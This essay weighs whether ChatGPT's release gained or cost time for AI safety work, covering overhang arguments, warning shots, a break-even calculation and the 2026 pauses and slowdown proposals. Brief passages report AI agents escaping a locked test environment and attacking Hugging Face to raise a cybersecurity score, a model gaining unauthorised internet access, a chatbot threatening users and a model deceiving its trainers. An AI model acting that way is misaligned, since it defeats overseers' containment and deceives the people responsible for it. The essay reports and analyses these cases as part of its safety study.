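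A Google chatbot would probably have taken longer. One commenter on Critch's post guessed that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases. Another gave a 50% chance of a Google competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and 90% before 2025. Both wrote after ChatGPT had given Google a reason to hurry, so their dates may be too early for a world without ChatGPT. Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model at one point, and Google had not turned it into a product. The second commenter did not expect Google to keep holding back.

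Image generators could also have caused alarm. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* listed DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion with ChatGPT as products that might make ordinary people want regulation. All three image generators were available in 2022, and illustrators objected, but Americans in general were no more worried about AI in mid-December 2022 than they had been in 2021, so pictures alone had not alarmed the public by then. More convincing fakes might have done so later. Americans now worry about them far more than about extinction.

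These candidates suggest a delay of between four months and two years. The delay could have been much longer if OpenAI had also not made its earlier bets on large language models, because there might have been no GPT-4 and less reason for Google to build a rival.

### Whether computing or ideas set the pace

A critic of OpenAI imagined two simplified worlds, one where the price of computing sets the pace of AI progress and another where new ideas do, to work out whether early products give people more warning or just use up time. In the first world, building GPT-3 and GPT-4 early only spreads the steps towards human-level AI over more years, so researchers get real models to examine sooner and nobody loses any time.

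In the second world, the necessary discoveries include the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and human feedback training. A successful product also encourages more people to look for the next discovery. Here OpenAI's work uses up serial time, the calendar time needed for research steps that must happen in order. Extra staff cannot replace that time. The company gets no credit for the alarm either, because the field would have reached something like ChatGPT anyway.

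The critic knew that both worlds were false, since better methods can make up for less computing and more computing can make up for worse methods, but thought the real one was closer to the second. Even if computing does set the pace, early products are harmless only if they do not attract money, because the amount of computing a company can use depends on its budget as well as on the price. At the recent rate of improvement, 49% more computing per dollar each year, a fivefold increase in spending buys as much computing as waiting four years for cheaper chips. The cheerful version of the first world assumes a fixed budget, but the budget is what a popular product is most likely to change. ChatGPT's success gave companies a reason to increase their spending on this scale.

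### When useful preparation could begin

Some of Critch's defenders argued that the lost years of research would not have been worth much. Before large language models, safety researchers often assumed that an advanced AI would pursue a stated goal like a computer program, without understanding what people meant by it. In one of their thought experiments, a device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies, however disastrous the means. Language models usually interpret their users' meaning fairly well, which makes the Outcome Pump look like weaker evidence that controlling AI will be very hard. According to one commenter, most research done without knowledge of language models would have been a dead end.

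Another participant restated this as a claim about the time between when researchers can make real technical progress and when human-level AI arrives. On this view, language models may have brought both dates forward, but the first by more than the second. The participant doubted the conclusion, guessing that language models come a fairly predictable time before human-level AI because they are impressive and practical enough to drive the rest of its development. In that case, delaying language models would delay both dates equally, and building them early would not give researchers more time.

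This argument supports building language models much more than it supports releasing ChatGPT. Safety researchers could already use text-davinci-002 and its successor through OpenAI's paid service, and a critic in the same discussion said researchers were doing good work with these models before most people had heard of them. The critic accepted that ChatGPT helped research a little but saw no great change in how researchers worked. Alexander had heard something similar from safety researchers, who said existing models already gave them plenty to work on. One thought the case for going faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

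The counter-reply seems right about laboratory research. But a mass release provides evidence that a few hundred specialists cannot produce about how millions of people will use a model and how it will affect them. That evidence helps companies limit misuse and officials write rules. It is less obvious how it helps anyone control a system much more capable than people.

### The overhang argument

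Christiano had a different reason for thinking that restraint would gain little time. He expected it to create an overhang, a gap between what AI can already do and what people have noticed or used. If safety researchers had avoided human feedback training so that language models stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated the models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he compared keeping models awkward to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would make people resist new ones.

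He applied the same reasoning to spending, and would much rather have transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than $1 billion. If runs are still cheap, a rich company or government can suddenly pay for one ten times as large. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold jump is about 17 months of progress at once, with no intermediate models to study. Such a jump is much harder when companies are already spending close to what they can afford.

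This argument works only if the overhang closes on its own and a company trying to use it up does not add to it. Critics noticed that Altman's plans to expand chip production did not fit well with OpenAI's case for moving early, because a larger supply of chips makes a larger jump possible. ChatGPT had a similar double effect, closing much of the gap in public understanding while attracting the money for data centres that can train far larger models.

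Christiano expected an overhang to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, but restraint would still have gained some time. He also valued time near the end more than time in 2023, and the overhang argument is much weaker for someone who thinks early theoretical work matters most.

### Fast and slow releases

The speed of the releases in early 2023 may have frightened people. One commenter thought ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines, but found it plausible that people would have got used to each product and hardly noticed the trend if Bing and GPT-4 had not followed so soon. The jump in American concern between December 2022 and August 2023 fits this explanation, but the experts' warnings could explain most of it equally well.

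If the commenter is right, OpenAI's argument and Critch's are in some tension, because it is difficult to credit the same releases with both letting the world adjust slowly and shocking it into action. OpenAI recommended gradual release because it gives people time to adapt, but people tend not to be alarmed by what they have adapted to. A company that followed Alexander's schedule and waited after every model might have prepared society well for chat assistants without ever prompting a summit about extinction.

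Later releases partly support the idea that people react less to advances in a technology they already know. Reasoning models were a large technical advance in 2024, but someone who already used ChatGPT to write emails might have noticed little difference. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some safety advocates worried that the release had given officials such as David Sacks a false sense of security.

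A bad product doesn't reliably alarm people either. One of Critch's readers asked whether Microsoft deserved even more praise than OpenAI, since its chatbot had threatened users and made the danger more obvious. Another replied that a company trying hard and failing is more worrying than one that has obviously rushed, but hadn't asked any ordinary people about this. Many who saw the threats concluded that Microsoft had a bug to fix, and in 2024 Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY", using the chatbot's code name.

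### The alarms of 2026

By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, so their novelty can't explain that year's official alarms. Officials reacted to a capability of Claude Mythos Preview and to an accident in which one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Neither alarm depended on a newly popular product, which supports the objection to Critch.

But Mythos appeared more than three years after ChatGPT, when models could already do serious damage. If no chat product had caused concern first, governments would have started paying attention at a much later stage of AI progress, whereas the objection assumes they would have started at the same stage. GPT-4 or a Google chatbot would probably have shortened this delay, but by how much depends on whether people would have noticed either of them without ChatGPT.

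The events of 2026 are limited evidence on whether governments would have reacted without chat assistants, because those that did react had already been dealing with AI risk for three years. Britain had its institute, the United States had its testing centre, and some officials knew whom to call. The money that followed ChatGPT had also helped pay for models as capable as Mythos. Without the chat boom, the alarm would have come later, and the world would probably have been less ready for it.

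*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a warning event to lead to effective action. The event must be likely and come early enough for people to respond. It must make a strong impression, happen over a short period and surprise people. They must attribute it to AI and react by wanting to restrain AI development, not by buying more AI. Somebody must also have a suitable policy ready.

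Cyberattacks meet some of these conditions easily. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused shortages and panic buying. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world. But people have expected worse attacks for years, and may get used to them as they become more frequent. They may also decide that they need AI for protection. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of an operation autonomously, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence.

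The American response to Mythos fits this prediction fairly well, since President Trump's June order provided for testing models and did not try to slow their development. ChatGPT's launch met some of the same conditions, because it was sudden and surprising, and AI was clearly responsible. But it made at least as many people want more AI as want less, and most governments had no policy ready to adopt for general-purpose models.

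### Warnings and the people who use them

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have still done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), by the campaigner Holly Elmore, argues that an AI disaster by itself would be no more useful as a warning. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

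Experts can also fail to act on a warning. Before ChatGPT, many safety researchers had agreed that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced such behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant, and journalists turned to other stories.

Elmore does count ChatGPT as a warning that worked, because almost everyone had believed that computers could not talk like that. It persuaded Elmore to leave a job in another field and start PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. A single conversation was enough because Elmore had thought for years about whether a machine could learn language without built-in grammar, and what it would mean if one did. The head of CeSIA also found that such preparation was needed when discussing Mythos with ministers' advisers.

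Some readers agreed but preferred the term "windows of opportunity", which does not require anyone to hope for a disaster. They suggested keeping policy proposals ready, getting to know officials in advance and saving the most alarming claims for a moment when people will listen. Elmore accepted this, provided enough people also do the slow work of persuasion between such moments. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost no one is working on what to do when a warning comes. A warning is also more useful to engineers who nearly understand their machine. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of NASA, which could work out exactly what had gone wrong after a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew because it was already close to having a working rocket.

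If prepared people matter this much, ChatGPT's most lasting benefit may be the advocates and officials it drew into the subject in time for the alarms of 2026. A GPT-4 chat assistant might have recruited many of the same people a few months later, leaving them about three years to prepare before Mythos. If the next alarm had been Mythos, they would have had to respond without that preparation.

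## Weighing extra safety work against lost time

A small calculation with round numbers can illustrate how much extra safety work would make up for a few lost weeks. The results are not estimates of what ChatGPT did. If popularity permanently raised safety effort by 10%, it could make up for about 16 lost weeks. If it doubled safety effort, but only half a year before something else would have, it could make up for about five days.

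### A break-even calculation

Suppose that people's yearly work on reducing the risk from advanced AI grows at a steady rate g, from the day of ChatGPT's release until advanced AI arrives T years later. Let one unit be the amount of work the field did per year at the time of the release. Without the popular product, the total by the time AI arrives is

(e^(gT) − 1) / g

Now suppose that popularity raises effort by a fraction m from the release onwards, but brings AI forward by d years. The total becomes

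(1 + m)(e^(g(T − d)) − 1) / g

The two totals are equal when

d = T − (1/g) ln(1 + (e^(gT) − 1)/(1 + m))

Popularity increases the total amount of safety work if the time lost is less than this, and reduces it if the time lost is greater.

If g = 0.3, safety work grows 35% a year, a little slower than the roughly 40% a year at which McAleese found the number of safety workers growing. With T = 10 and m = 0.1, d is 0.30 years, or about 16 weeks. By the end of the ten years the field does 20 times as much work per week as at the start, so the last 16 weeks contain about 9% of all the work. Increasing the work done before then by 10% is just enough to make up for losing those weeks.

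Making up for the 1–4 weeks that Christiano estimates were lost to the release would therefore take a lasting increase of 0.6% to 2.5%, and making up for Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks would take about 5% to 10%. The field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. For a 10% increase, about 100 of them would have to be there because of ChatGPT, and for a 2.5% increase, about 27. Both numbers seem possible, judging only by the attention the release attracted, but nobody has traced enough careers to know.

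ChatGPT's benefit to safety is much smaller if something else would soon have had the same effect. Suppose the alarm doubled safety effort, but a later product would have doubled it anyway six months afterwards. The only gain is the extra work done in those six months, about 28 weeks of work at the 2022 rate. Ten years later, growth has made the field 20 times as fast as in 2022 and the alarm has doubled that to 40 times, so the field does the same amount of work in 0.7 weeks.

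That is less than even Christiano's lowest estimate of the time lost. Even if greater alarm multiplied safety effort by a hundred, half a year's head start would make up for no more than 1.4 weeks, because the weeks lost at the end would also be a hundred times as productive. A longer head start helps more. The likely substitutes for ChatGPT would have come between four months and two years later, and over that range an early doubling of effort makes up for between half a week and 3.6 weeks.

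| Yearly growth in safety effort | Lasting 5% rise | Lasting 10% rise | Lasting 50% rise | Doubling, half a year early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 weeks | 47 weeks | 173 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 22% (g = 0.2) | 11 weeks | 21 weeks | 88 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 35% (g = 0.3) | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 66 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 49% (g = 0.4) | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| 82% (g = 0.6) | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 0.04 weeks |

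These figures all assume ten years between the release and advanced AI. Faster growth lowers them all, because more of the work then happens in the final weeks. Safety funding roughly tripled in 2026, which is faster than any growth rate in the table, but it could not keep tripling for a decade.

Ten years may also be too long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts the median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is about six years after ChatGPT's release. With T = 6 and 35% growth, a lasting 10% rise makes up for 14 lost weeks instead of 16, and the early doubling makes up for 2.3 instead of 0.7. The field has less time to grow, so early work is a larger share of the total.

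### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that twice the effort produces twice the progress, which overstates progress in a crowded field. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave diminishing returns to simultaneous effort as one reason why safety researchers add little to the overall pace of AI development. Safety research presumably has diminishing returns too. Suppose that doubling the effort in a given year produces only 41% more results (a square-root rule). A lasting 10% rise in effort then makes up for 13 weeks of lost time, somewhat less than before, while the early doubling makes up for 1.8 weeks, which is more than before. Diminishing returns reduce what the extra people achieve, but they also make the crowded final weeks less valuable.

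Researchers may also make the easy discoveries first, so each unit of work achieves less than the one before. This doesn't change the calculation, because two worlds that have done the same total amount of work have still made the same progress.

Christiano thinks most useful safety work needs systems close to being dangerous. To reflect this, suppose the value of an hour's work rises by 35% a year as models improve, on top of the growth in effort. If the better models arrive on fixed dates, the result is the same as in the bottom row of the table, where a lasting 10% rise makes up for only 8 weeks. But a release that brings dangerous AI forward probably brings the models before it forward too. Researchers then still get to study every model, each a little sooner, and the figure returns to 16 weeks. In either case, the early doubling makes up for half a day at most, because it adds work when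 there is little worth studying.

Christiano also argued, in a footnote about his own work at OpenAI, that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was not a major harm and might even be a benefit, partly because people did so little risk-reducing work per week in 2018. This seems to contradict the calculation, where the lost weeks are the busiest ones. Which view is right depends on why safety effort grows. If it grows over time as people finish their training and organisations mature, an earlier arrival cuts off the busy weeks at the end. But if it grows because AI becomes more impressive, the growth also comes sooner, and the world loses a few weeks near the beginning, when little safety work is being done.

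This assumption matters most. If safety effort depends entirely on how advanced AI is, the early doubling makes up for about 13 weeks instead of 0.7, because people lose 13 weeks of ordinary effort and gain 13 weeks of doubled effort. That is well inside Habryka's range. A lasting 10% rise would make up for more than three years. The evidence is mixed. Coefficient Giving says it increased its spending mainly because AI was advancing quickly, which supports Christiano's version. But experienced mentors are among the field's scarcest resources, and the release of a new model doesn't help people gain that experience faster.

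The usual argument that no amount of extra effort can replace lost weeks is based on serial time, the time needed for research steps that must happen one after another. If a line of research needs ten years of consecutive steps and AI arrives a week before they are finished, the last step stays unfinished however many people join. If the research needs only nine of the ten years available, losing 16 weeks does no damage. A smooth exchange rate between weeks and effort is misleading for such research, because losing a few weeks can either prevent it from being finished or make no difference.

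But ChatGPT's release could also add serial time for work that begins only once people are alarmed, such as building a government testing body or negotiating a law. If the alarm came 26 weeks early and AI came 1 to 16 weeks early, that work gained 10 to 25 weeks, while research already under way in 2022 lost 1 to 16 weeks. Someone who expects theory to solve the problem should therefore regret the release more than someone who expects institutions to solve it.

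Finally, some of the extra money may pay for work that doesn't reduce risk. If half of a 10% increase is useless, the increase makes up for 8 lost weeks instead of 16, and if nine-tenths is useless, for less than two. This reduction applies only if the new money is spent less well than the old. If half of all safety spending has always been wasted, the break-even point stays at 16 weeks. The new money may be less focused, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, covers much more than the control of advanced AI.

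Some work counted as AI safety can do harm. Christiano warned against assuming that any progress in human feedback training is also progress in safety, and wanted researchers to show that their work addresses an important way in which AI could fail. A project that mainly makes chat assistants more useful might count as safety spending while speeding up AI development, adding to the lost time that the spending was supposed to make up for.

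### Pauses that happened

Policy can lengthen the time that remains, while extra research can only make better use of it. A rule that delayed dangerous AI by 16 weeks would make up for all the time lost under Habryka's highest estimate, and the added weeks would come late, when the field is largest. Companies, officials and researchers talked a great deal about such delays in 2026, but actual pauses were few and short.

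OpenAI paused some of its own work at least three times. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a locked testing environment to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported at the time. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

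The August and September pauses add up to about 25 days. They probably delayed advanced AI by much less, because they covered only part of one company's work and its rivals carried on. The pauses followed accidents and security problems, so ChatGPT's fame in 2022 did little to cause them.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios, gave a median estimate that this would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues. He thought the model used for the estimate somewhat understated the delay. If the estimate is roughly right, adding up the lengths of pauses greatly exaggerates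 the time they gain.

### Proposals for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the tools to be available if needed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* strongly endorsed the request and pointed out that it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

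In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

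Amodei's November essay proposed requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

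Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such waits would gain. Lifland estimated the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
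|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The gains are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Still, 126 days is 18 weeks, more than Habryka's highest estimate of the time lost to ChatGPT. Even the 14-day wait, if Anthropic's rivals adopted it and everyone kept to it, would add more than Christiano's four weeks to the time before superintelligence.

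Neither comes close to the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland called the waiting period promising but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

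Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

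A limit on capability could delay companies by anything from no time, if the safeguards were ready in time, to years, if nobody could make them work. It could therefore be much stronger than a fixed wait, but only if someone independent decides whether the safeguards are good enough. No government has yet made either proposal law.

### What political will might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much a serious political effort would reduce the risk of takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he put the risk at about 45% under what he calls Plan D, which is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7% under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown.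 He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which cuts the benefit from 38 percentage points to 26.

These are one person's tentative judgements, and the size of the revision shows how unsettled they are. But even the lower benefit is large enough that a small change in the chance of a serious agreement could outweigh everything in the calculation about research effort.

*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Greenblatt worked on, describes Plan A in detail. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is about 520 weeks. If a week is worth the same whenever it comes, raising the chance of such a delay by 3 percentage points is worth about 16 certain weeks, enough to balance Habryka's highest estimate. An increase of 0.8 percentage points is enough to balance Christiano's four weeks. This comparison leaves out the enforcement and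 openness that Plan A would also bring, so the break-even increase might be smaller.

Popularity might also have made Plan A less likely, as Habryka's worry about regulating Google and Microsoft suggests. If the release lowered the chance of a ten-year slowdown by 3%, that did about as much harm as directly losing 16 weeks. Nobody can measure changes of this size in the chance of a treaty, so the most important term in the comparison is also the least certain.

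The scenario's critics doubt that an agreement would hold AI back for so long. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers still free to publish would probably find a much more efficient learning algorithm that could produce dangerous AI on modest, unmonitored hardware. Another replied that Plan A also includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter limits on sharing ideas, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

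Plan A also depends on the United States and China reaching a deal by 2029. Amodei says the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
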